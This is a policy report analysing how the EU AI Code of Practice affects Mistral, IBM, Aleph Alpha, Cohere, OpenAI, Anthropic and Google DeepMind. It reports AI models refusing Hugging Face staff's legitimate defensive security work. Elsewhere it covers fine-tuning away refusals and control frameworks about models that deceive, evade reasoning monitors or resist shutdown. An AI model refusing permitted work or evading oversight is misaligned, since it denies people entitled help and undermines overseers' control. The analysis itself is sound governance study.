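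Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip did as much useful work as Microsoft's did in pre-training MAI-Thinking-1, the cluster needed about 63 days to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning after the preview, which at the same pace would have added 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The actual addition was surely smaller, because reinforcement learning uses chips less fully and Mistral was serving the preview on the same infrastructure. Large 4 could still be below the threshold if Mistral used closer to 15 trillion tokens than 30 trillion. But it is much more likely than Large 3 to have crossed it, and because it came from a new training run, Mistral cannot use the later deadline for older models.

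If Large 4 is over the threshold, Mistral can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced or, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, that it poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. Mistral would have some evidence that Large 4 trails the best models. The final version scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Nolan.

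Mistral's own advertising would make the argument difficult, however. Mistral calls Large 4 "one of the world's strongest AI models for cybersecurity" and places it in the top five worldwide on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. It reports that the model solved 93% of the 40 Cybench challenges, of which Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite solved 10% on its own. On one test, in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model. That ranking somewhat overstates its relative ability, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero by refusing the task. But those refusals would not reassure a regulator worried about cyber offence, who could designate Large 4 even if it is below the threshold.

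If the safety chapter applies and the preview counts as putting the model on the market, Mistral had to approve a framework by 22 September, send the AI Office at least an interim Model Report by 6 October, and send the full report by 27 October, two days before anyone could download the weights.

### Safeguards on a model anyone can alter

Mistral has good reasons for releasing weights. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, and Nolan reports that Mistral's customers in regulated industries worry about being cut off in this way. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open Chinese model. A defender with a private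 copy of Large 4 would not have faced those refusals.

Stock argues that once a model's weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". This means that criminals also keep their access, and that a regulator cannot cut off access if it decides after release that the model is too dangerous. The AI Office can ask Mistral to correct or withdraw the model, but Mistral cannot retrieve copies from other people's computers.

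This makes several of the Code's requirements harder to meet. Samwald and colleagues list fine-tuning as an attack that safeguards must withstand, but, as with Ergo, anyone with a private copy of the model can try to train away its refusals and escape the developer's monitoring. Mistral's *Usage Policy* also explicitly excludes its open models and any products that run on a customer's own infrastructure.

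Mistral also offers Shieldstral, an open model that checks content against rules a developer writes in ordinary language (Le Monde Informatique, *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA*). It can help a company that wants to run a safe product, but an attacker would leave it out.

A convincing safety argument for Large 4 would therefore have to assume that the safeguards have been removed. Mistral would need to show that the model without them gives an attacker little help beyond what other open models already give, or remove dangerous knowledge during training, for example by filtering the data. Its comparison with rival models would have to be thorough, because Large 4 is far more capable than Mistral's models from before July 2025 and so probably doesn't qualify for the Code's shortcut for "similarly safe" models.

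When it released the weights, Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, up from about 95% in the preview. That was more than any other open model Mistral tested, including Kimi K3 at 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 51%. These results are useful for assessing the model as Mistral ships it, but they don't show how it behaves after someone has trained the refusals away. Searches found no comparable results from Mistral for the other three specified risks.

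Open weights make some of the Code easier to follow. Outside researchers can test Large 4 and remove the safeguards from their own copy without asking permission, whereas they need a closed developer's cooperation for both. The weights also need protection from theft only until release. Until then, a thief could get the model before Mistral had finished testing it.

### Too large for the lighter rules?

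Mistral might hope to use the Code's allowances for smaller companies. The EU counts a firm as a small mid-cap if it has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or total assets of at most €129 million. At a plausible price of €35,000 each, the 3,800 chips alone would be worth €133 million, which is above the asset limit, so if Mistral owns them, its status probably depends on its turnover. Mistral supplies large banks and manufacturers, so its turnover may well be over the limit too, although firms generally keep their status until they have exceeded the limits for two years in a row.

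Qualifying would lighten Mistral's reporting and oversight duties but would not excuse it from writing a framework.

### A private framework or none

If the chapter applies to Large 4 and Mistral has complied, the Code has had a larger effect at Mistral than at Microsoft or Amazon, because Mistral started without any framework. The public might see none of this effect, because the Code often lets a company send its documents to the AI Office without publishing even a summary.

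Mistral's release of Large 4 is the best public sign that its practices changed. In the weeks between preview and release, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" for red teaming. Staged access is one of the safeguards Samwald and colleagues suggest, and the Code also calls for giving outside evaluators access to a version with few safeguards.

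But Mistral had commercial reasons to do the same thing. Its partners were also potential customers, and the results it published from them read like endorsements. For example, the consulting firm Booz Allen praised the model's low cost and its ability to find flaws in source code. Mistral said its work with security vendors tested the model's strengths in reproducing and patching vulnerabilities. It did not report whether the state authorities found anything worrying, or whether any finding could have stopped the release. On the first day of the preview, it had announced that it would release the weights by the end of the month, which suggests it did not expect the tests to change its plans.

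Mistral's silence about a safety framework is harder to interpret than a more open company's would be. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* explains the company's low score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For example, it gives Mistral no points on one indicator because the company doesn't disclose which of its products supply the most user data for training. A company that reveals so little about its data might also have a finished framework that it hasn't published.

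Still, publishing even a shortened version would take almost no effort and would let Mistral say it had kept its Seoul promise. Mistral has not done so, which makes it somewhat more likely that it has no finished framework, or only one that would not stand up well to public scrutiny.

The AI Office can find out more by demanding documents or running its own evaluations. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that providers still partly define for themselves what counts as "frontier" and when they have tested enough, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices. For Mistral, the first such choice is whether to treat Large 4 as a systemic-risk model, which depends largely on a token count the company has not published.

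## IBM, Aleph Alpha and Cohere: signatories that the safety chapter may not bind

IBM's and Aleph Alpha's known models are so far below the AI Act's threshold that, unlike with Mistral, no plausible token count would put them above it. The safety chapter therefore almost certainly does not bind either firm. Cohere's newest large model is probably below the threshold too, but an older one is less clearly below it.

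### How far the models are from the threshold

IBM is the easiest to check because it discloses its own figures. In its answers for Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM estimates that training Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP, based on the chips' measured speed and the hours they ran. The usual approximation, using 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, gives a similar 5.76 × 10^23, so it should work for other Granite models too. The whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold for a single model.

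IBM released its newest family, Granite 4.2, in August 2026. According to Kili Technology's *Data Story*, which draws on IBM's documents, the largest version is a dense model with 30 billion parameters, and IBM used about 15 trillion tokens for pre-training. Its training compute was therefore roughly

6 × 3 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

or just over a quarter of the threshold. The European Commission also counts computation spent on private synthetic data, and about a trillion of the tokens were synthetic code. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so IBM could have closed the gap this way only with a generator that had about 3.7 trillion active parameters. The generators it named for earlier Granite models, such as Mixtral-8x22B, are a tiny fraction of that size.

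Aleph Alpha's newest model, Kolibri, came out in October 2026. It has 78 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion for each token (Kumar, 2026, *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*). The company's older Pharia-1-LLM-7B has 7 billion parameters. I found no training token count for either model, but to reach the threshold, Pharia would have needed 16 times as many training tokens as Granite 4.2 used, and Kolibri 32 times as many.

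Cohere's Command A+, released in May 2026, has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active. It would reach the threshold after training on 67 trillion tokens, twice as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1. Cohere has not published how many tokens it used to train the model. The EU's template for training-data summaries would not reveal the number either, because its highest band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

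Command A, the predecessor of Command A+, is harder to rule out. Cohere's earlier Command models were dense, according to VentureBeat, and Command A has about 111 billion parameters. It would have reached the threshold after training on 15 trillion tokens, the same amount IBM used for a much smaller model. Searches found no token count for Command A. If it did reach the threshold, the August 2027 deadline for older models applies.

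| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.0 8B | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 208 trillion |
| IBM Granite 4.2 30B | 30 billion | About 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 56 trillion |
| Aleph Alpha Pharia-1-LLM-7B | 7 billion | Not found | Unknown | 238 trillion |
| Aleph Alpha Kolibri | 3.5 billion | Not found | Unknown | 476 trillion |
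| Cohere Command A | About 111 billion | Not found | Unknown | 15 trillion |
| Cohere Command A+ | 25 billion | Not found | Unknown | 67 trillion |

The Commission could designate one of these models despite its low compute, but none seems a likely candidate. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* reports that Command A+ scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a coding test. That is a big improvement on its predecessor's 3%, but it does not suggest that Command A+ is among the world's most advanced models. Kolibri is not even the strongest open reasoning model, according to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026).

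### What IBM and Aleph Alpha had instead of a safety framework

IBM joined the Seoul commitments in 2024 and responded in February 2025 with a short article, *Trustworthy AI at scale*, which describes how its existing governance "aligns with" the commitments' main objectives. The article refers readers to a guide for the Granite models with four steps: data preparation; training and alignment; evaluation and screening for vulnerabilities; and continuous feedback. Much of the rest lists alliances, research labs and open-source tools that IBM has supported.

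Some of these activities help other companies use AI more safely. For example, IBM has released models that detect risky prompts and answers. But the article contains no capability thresholds, tests of whether models can help with weapons, or conditions for stopping a release, which were the main requirements of the Seoul commitments.

IBM has also obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. IBM presents this as evidence of measurable safeguards and transparent processes. An outside firm, Schellman, audited the company and had access to Granite's training data, so the certification is stronger evidence than IBM's own description of its governance. But it is unrelated to the Code, and a company can have good procedures for managing AI without ever testing whether its model could help someone make nerve gas.

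Aleph Alpha took part in drafting the Code. Its *A Signature and a Stance* gives three reasons for signing: transparency towards customers and authorities, obligations that scale with a provider's size, and enforcement through dialogue. It does not mention weapons, loss of control or any other severe risk. Aleph Alpha writes that the Code "affirms our direction" and points to the model cards and documentation it was already publishing, so the company evidently did not expect the Code to change much about how it works.

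### Cohere's case against testing for catastrophe

Cohere did publish a safety framework, which SaferAI's researchers scored at 8%. Cohere (2025) wrote it for business customers and rated possible harms by their likelihood and severity in a company's daily work. For example, it rated discriminatory summaries of job applications as high on both.

Cohere decided against the other kind of framework, which sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risks. It writes that studies of dangerous abilities such as autonomous research are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It adds that research on biological weapons looks mostly at access to information, ignores the later steps an attacker would need to complete, and does not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere's framework therefore covers only risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

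The criticism was fairly reasonable in February 2025. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen adds little danger if a search engine explains it just as well, and many early tests could not show whether a model added anything beyond search. The criticism is less convincing now, because Amazon's large uplift study found that a model helped people plan radiological attacks. Weak evidence is also a reason to run better tests. Cohere writes that "more work is needed" on methods but does not promise to do any of it on its own models.

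Cohere's rule for launching a model has a related weakness. Cohere considers a model ready if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. This comparison can show that a model has become more biased or easier to break into, but it can't detect a danger that Cohere has never measured.

The Code also allows firms to compare a new model with an old one, but a higher score on the relevant benchmarks rules out its shortcut for "similarly safe" models, whereas under Cohere's rule a higher score counts as a success.

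If the safety chapter turned out to bind Cohere, this framework would not be enough. Cohere would have to assess the risks of weapons and loss of control, define tiers of dangerous capability and set criteria for acceptable risk. It would also have to add oversight from outside its research team, because the chief executive has delegated the final decision on releases to the chief scientist. Cohere's security measures are a better starting point. They include tight limits on access to unreleased weights, rewards for people who find flaws, and tests in which outsiders try to break into the software packages it uses to deliver models.

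Cohere's reasoning also applies less well to its products than it once did. In its framework, Cohere rated malware and child abuse material as unlikely because employers control how their staff use company software. It acknowledged that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. In May 2026 it released the weights of Command A+ under an open licence, so anyone can now run the model without an employer's oversight. METR listed no update to the framework as of December 2025, and searches found none since.

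### Documents the firms produced after signing

The transparency and copyright duties do apply to these firms, because the law imposes them on every provider, whether or not it signed the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains this for training-data summaries. The Code only offers a standard way to meet the duties on documentation and copyright.

Cohere's web page for Command A+ is the clearest sign of the Code's influence at any of the three firms. It lists the provider, release date, dependencies, architecture, inputs and outputs, size, licence, required hardware and types of training data, much as the Code's documentation form does. A company building a product on Command A+ can find most of what it needs there, but no safety test results.

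Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) is dated 31 July 2026, ten weeks after the model entered the EU market and two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. Providers must publish this summary when they place a model on the market, so Cohere was apparently late, and the prospect of fines explains the date better than its signing of the Code a year earlier. Many other providers did the same, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

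The summary also says that Cohere used its own crawler for some web data until August 2025, the month the AI Act's duties began, and then retired it. The Act may have prompted this change, but Cohere gives no reason, so the timing could be a coincidence. Cohere still buys data from other companies that may use crawlers, and says its policy is to require them to respect websites' refusals. If the rules did prompt the change, they may have moved some of the crawling to suppliers that Cohere does not name.

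AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker, grades these summaries and lists models that appear to lack one.

| Company | Signed the full Code | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | Yes | Kolibri | A+ | C+ |
| Cohere | Yes | Command A+ | C | C |
| IBM | Yes | Granite 4.0 H, 4.1 and 4.2 | None found | None found |
| NVIDIA | No | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
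| Meta | No | Muse Spark | C | D+ |

NVIDIA did not sign the Code but is ahead of Cohere and IBM, which suggests that signing is not the main reason companies write good summaries. Aleph Alpha received AIAL's highest grade for transparency, which only one other entry shares. That fits the company's habits before it signed, when it was already advertising Pharia as complying with EU copyright and privacy law.

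IBM's missing summaries are surprising given how well it did on Stanford's transparency index. There, it named its five largest public sources of data, its web crawler and four companies that license data to it, which is more than many of the official summaries contain. It could probably fill in the EU's form in a few days, and the open licence on its Granite models does not exempt it from publishing the summaries. But AIAL found some companies' summaries only by accident, so it may have missed IBM's. AIAL also lists missing summaries for some models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

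### A reputation for following European rules

Signing probably helps these companies sell. Aleph Alpha and Cohere offer "sovereign AI", which Fortune (2026) describes as systems that give countries an alternative to American and Chinese technology. The Decoder reports that Germany's government plans to be a major customer of both companies and to prioritize such systems in public purchasing. Refusing to sign would have been as awkward for them as for Mistral. LeMagIT lists respect for European law among Kolibri's main selling points, along with its German-language ability.

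This gives the firms a reason to improve what customers ask about, such as where data is stored and whether its use is legal. A bank choosing a model for its call centre is unlikely to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Commercial pressure may therefore improve compliance with the transparency and copyright chapters but not with the safety chapter.

Signatories can also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. The European Commission opened it to signatories in general, so a firm without a systemic-risk model could learn there what it would need if it trained one. Searches found no sign that IBM, Aleph Alpha or Cohere has prepared a framework this way, though they could easily have done so privately.

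### Whether lower risk justifies the exemption

For IBM and Aleph Alpha, the safety chapter's effect on testing for severe risks is probably close to zero, because B is zero in the rough formula for change. It would be unfair to count them as failures of the Code, since the chapter may not bind them.

The exemption makes sense if their models add little to what an attacker can already get. Anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can download Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would gain very little from using Kolibri instead. A full set of expert studies and outside evaluations for each small model would cost a company like Aleph Alpha money and probably not make anyone safer.

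But training compute is only a rough guide to danger. A good 2026 model can match GPT-4, which CSET placed in the systemic-risk class, on many tasks with much less training compute. Because the legal standard rises over time, a firm's models can stay exempt while becoming as capable as those that worried lawmakers.

The argument that these models pose less risk would also be stronger if someone had measured that risk. Amazon ran weapons and hacking tests on Nova 2.0 Lite even though that model may also be below the threshold. IBM could cheaply run the multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry on Granite 4.2 and publish the scores next to those of other open models. Low or similar scores would support the exemption. Without such tests, outsiders have to infer from general benchmarks that the model is harmless. That inference is probably right for Kolibri, but a little less certain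 for Command A+, which Cohere built to carry out multi-step tasks with tools.

### The next models

IBM has little reason to train a systemic-risk model. In August, IBM (2026) announced a partnership under which its consulting business will offer clients OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI remains the provider of those models and must meet the Code's safety duties for them, unless IBM modifies one so heavily that IBM becomes a provider itself.

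Cohere is more likely to cross the threshold. In September it signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval. Cohere says the combined company will use the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. That headcount alone would disqualify it from the Code's allowances for smaller firms, so Aleph Alpha would lose the proportionality it gave as a reason for signing.

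The merged company could certainly afford a larger model. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reports that Cohere was seeking C$7 billion in October from investors including Canada, Nvidia and Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. At the speed IBM measured for its own training runs, reaching the threshold would take

10^25 / (6.8 × 10^17) ≈ 1.5 × 10^7 chip-hours

At a rental price of US$3 per chip-hour, that comes to about US$44 million, less than 1% of what Cohere wanted to raise. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot, but Cohere could still afford it. Its strategy is a better reason than cost to expect smaller models. Cohere designed Command A+ to run on two chips because many customers want to keep the model on their own hardware.

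Cohere also plans to buy AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws. A model that becomes good at finding flaws could attract the AI Office's attention even below the threshold, because cyber offence is one of the four specified risks. Cohere would then need a framework for risks it decided in 2025 not to measure, and Aleph Alpha has no framework to bring to the merger.

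## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: what the Code changed for the leading labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, unlike IBM and Aleph Alpha, could not sign the Code without taking on its safety duties. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, opens with a statement from the chapter's lead drafters, who assumed it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers. The statement lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models the chapter covers. So if the Code changed little at these labs, either they were already doing most of what it requires or they have not made the changes it requires.

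### What companies had already written down

The best evidence that the three labs already did most of what the Code requires comes from a study of its third draft. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Lily Stelling, Mick Yang and colleagues, April 2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure in the draft. For most measures, it found such passages from at least five companies.

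Most of the draft therefore resembled something several companies had already written. But a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it matches. For example, a company's statement that it might consult outside experts is only a loose precedent for mandatory outside evaluation. The five companies also do not necessarily include all three leading labs. The study includes a disclaimer that it does not indicate legal compliance.

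Some of the overlap is deliberate. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. A rule modelled on companies' existing practice can still change those companies, because before the rule they could drop the practice whenever they liked.

A few of the Code's requirements had little precedent. None of the three labs' frameworks covered harmful manipulation in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks later that year and gave none of the three more than 25% for internal audit.

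The labs were slow to fill these gaps publicly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the final Code's measures with the companies' current frameworks. Anthropic's framework dated from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April, both before the Code was published. Only Google DeepMind had revised its main framework since.

### Google DeepMind borrowed the Code's wording

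Google DeepMind published that revision, version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the AI Act's duties began. The framework is based on "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Early-warning tests estimate how close a model is to each level. Before the company releases a model that has reached one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

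Google DeepMind's main addition was a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory, but it has gone further than Microsoft, which listed the risk without defining a level for it. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new manipulation tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

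Google DeepMind's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), does not mention the Code. It credits outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice, and presents the manipulation level as a product of the company's own research.

The wording suggests that the Code mattered too. Google DeepMind promises to revisit the framework early if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been "materially undermined", which is almost exactly the Code's trigger for a reassessment. That reassessment considers how well the framework manages "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act. Flynn and colleagues describe misaligned models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. The Code's definition of loss of control uses the same three verbs in the same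 order.

Google evidently consulted the Code when writing its safety framework. This is good evidence that the Code affected the framework's text, but weaker evidence that it affected the company's tests. The research on manipulation predates the Code, so Google might have added the manipulation category anyway, perhaps later.

Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. The table shows the changes that matter most for the comparison with the Code.

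| Provision | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds below the critical levels | None | One for weapons, one for stealth and situational awareness |
| Loss of control | Two illustrative levels, no rule for accepting the risk | One level, with regular risk assessments and a rule for accepting the risk |
| Security for models that reach a misuse level | Level 2 on a scale by the research organisation RAND | Level 2 plus measures against insiders and non-state attackers |
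| Conditions for accepting the risk of a dangerous model | Given as examples | Given as conditions |
| Response if a model sets off an alert but is far from the critical level | May include more tests | May include changing the alert threshold |
| Small releases to trusted testers | No exception | Google may skip the main test of dangerous abilities |
| Yearly duty | Update the framework | Review the framework |

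Two of the additions closely match requirements in the Code. The Code requires protection against insiders and non-state attackers, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names the same two groups in its list of changes. The Code also requires criteria for accepting loss-of-control risk, which version 3.0 of the framework explicitly omitted.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework kept only the lower of the two levels for loss of control in version 3.0. The higher level described a model that could undermine human control even while people monitored its written reasoning. Google DeepMind acknowledged in version 3.0 that it was still researching what to do about such a model, and version 3.1 has no equivalent statement.

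The new rule on alerts is also looser, because it lets Google move an alert threshold after a model crosses it. The threshold is supposed to leave a margin of safety, and being able to move it makes that margin smaller than it seems. There may be good technical reasons to move it, for instance if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, but the framework requires only that Google itself judge that the risk remains acceptable and the model is far from the critical level.

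Google replaced its yearly update with a yearly review, lowering its commitment to the Code's minimum. Microsoft made a similar reduction by halving the frequency of its own reviews.

Governance was Google DeepMind's weakest area in SaferAI's scores, and the Code's demands on governance were among its most detailed. Version 3.1 of the company's framework adds one paragraph on governance, in which the company promises that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". A GovAI researcher reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and objected that the paragraph doesn't explain who decides what, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher still judged the update an improvement overall, mainly because of its lower thresholds and stronger security.

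The Code also requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. Google's new changelog explains only how, so the company has never publicly attributed anything in either version to the Code.

### OpenAI's summary for regulators

OpenAI openly credits the Code. On 28 May 2026, about two months before the Commission could impose fines, it published a new *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework the Code requires and the framework California requires. It covers exactly the Code's four specified risks and defines three tiers for three of them.

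| Tier | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Completes complex tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Works at expert level on long tasks; reliably evades detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
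| 3 | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people | Outperforms the best experts; monitoring cannot rule out that it evades human control |

Much of this is relabelled from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The upper two tiers for weapons and cyberattacks follow that framework's "high" and "critical" thresholds almost word for word. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) writes that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

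OpenAI still measures how much a model helps novices make weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, new open models cannot make OpenAI's next model look safer by comparison, which can happen under Microsoft's and Amazon's policies.

The tiers for loss of control are a substantive change because they combine autonomy, deception and unauthorised action in one scale. OpenAI warns that these tiers, apart from the parts about AI improving itself, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". OpenAI's examples for the lowest cyber tier include coordinated campaigns against several organisations, so the tier covers more than most people would call low risk.

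Harmful manipulation is the best test of the Code's influence, because OpenAI had dropped it as a risk category and then restored it. According to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, OpenAI removed manipulation from the Preparedness Framework's risk categories in April 2025, three months before the Code. It is hard to think of a reason for its return other than the Code.

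Manipulation has returned in little more than name, however. OpenAI's section on it mentions a "risk tier" but defines none. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but writes that its approach to manipulation is still in the early stages. It argues that monitoring after release works better than tests before release, because influence operations depend on how people use a model. That is a reasonable argument about catching propaganda campaigns, but a less convincing reason to have no tiers, since OpenAI could test a model's persuasiveness before release, as Google DeepMind says it does.

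OpenAI also made the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes". This formally meets the Code's requirement for board oversight. The board will see important changes to the framework, but it is unclear whether it could stop a release that managers in San Francisco want.

The public text of OpenAI's framework is weaker than the Code on outside evaluation. OpenAI writes that it "may" obtain input from external experts, including independent evaluators. The Code also requires forecasts of when a company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached, and OpenAI does not publish any. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office could include both these forecasts and a firmer commitment to outside evaluation.

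Two months later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) explained how the company's practices match the Code. The post appeared on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained the power to issue fines. Most of the practices it lists predate the Code: tests before release, system cards (OpenAI's public reports on a model's risks), a network of outside red teamers, and the Preparedness Framework. The main addition is the document from May. OpenAI presents this as continuity, which supports the claim that the Code changed little, but the company also has an interest in appearing to have been responsible all along.

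### Anthropic's two policies

Of the three labs, Anthropic gives the Code the least credit. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, and described transparency, safety and accountability as "values that have long been championed by Anthropic". It had also introduced its most important recent safeguards in May 2025, before the Code came out. These were stronger protection against model theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

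In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as its answer to California's law "and other regulatory requirements". It wrote that much of the content reflected practices it had followed for years. Its summary lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. The summary does not mention harmful manipulation, the one risk specified in the Code that California's law would not have led Anthropic to include. Anthropic may cover manipulation in documents for the AI Office, but nothing in its public account suggests that the Code added a risk to its list.

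The compliance framework left Anthropic free to rewrite its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, it mentioned the Code only as evidence of its own influence, saying that governments had begun to require the kind of framework it had pioneered. This has some truth as an account of where the Code's ideas came from, but it doesn't explain how the Code then affected Anthropic.

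Version 3.0 added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on. The reports, due every three to six months, explain how its models' abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate to one another, and why the company decided to proceed. Williams and Freund note that the reports' content is broadly consistent with what companies are expected to report under the Code.

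Anthropic traces the Risk Reports to a May 2025 report on its safeguards rather than to the Code, though the similarity could mean that the Code inspired them. The company had also promised separate reports on sabotage when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. The Code probably made the Risk Reports easier to produce, since Anthropic has to assemble similar material for the AI Office anyway. Anthropic published them voluntarily, which makes them more useful to outsiders than a private Model Report.

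The same version dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic argued that a lab that pauses alone falls behind less careful competitors. It now makes a short list of commitments regardless of what other labs do. It has moved more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and writes in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

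Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but came to think that an honest, weaker policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Later versions made smaller changes, for separate reasons. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) gives its reasons for each change and attributes none of these later changes to the Code.

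| Lab | New since July 2025 | Mostly relabelled | Weakened | Credits the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation level and tests, lower thresholds, stronger security | Steps of the risk assessment | Alert thresholds, yearly updates, higher level for loss of control | No, but borrows its wording |
| OpenAI | Loss-of-control tiers, Irish board oversight, manipulation in name | Weapons and cyber tiers | Little in this document | Yes, together with California's law |
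| Anthropic | Risk Reports, Roadmap, compliance framework | Much of the compliance framework | Pause, future security, list of risks | Only as a requirement it meets elsewhere |

### Heavier duties for stronger models

The texts alone may understate the Code's effect on these labs, because the same requirement means more work for a company with a stronger model. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the depth of an assessment depends on the risk. Companies must use methods that are at least state of the art unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with simpler ones. A developer whose model fails basic biology questions can therefore skip more demanding tests for biological risk.

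Anthropic writes that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, though they don't prove that it is high either. The company supported a large trial in a physical laboratory to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A company in this position has to make a much harder safety argument in its Model Report than Amazon did for Nova 2.0 Lite.

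The leading labs must also do this more often. Anthropic has released at least five Opus models, from 4.5 to 5.5, since the duties began, while Mistral has released two flagship models. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because any Opus models that share a training run count as one. The August 2027 deadline for older models reduces it further, since that deadline covers all three of the drafters' examples.

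Even for newer models, the labs can use exceptions. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, but sees no need if it plans to release a more capable one within a month. OpenAI releases models so frequently that it could use this exception fairly often. The exception makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, but less so if customers keep using both.

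The Code's provisions on outside evaluation probably changed less for these labs. OpenAI already worked with the American and British governments' testing institutes, and none of the three labs promises in its public documents to have every new model independently tested. Google DeepMind says it may involve outsiders "where appropriate". When Anthropic launched version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that its current models did not yet require outside review of a Risk Report.

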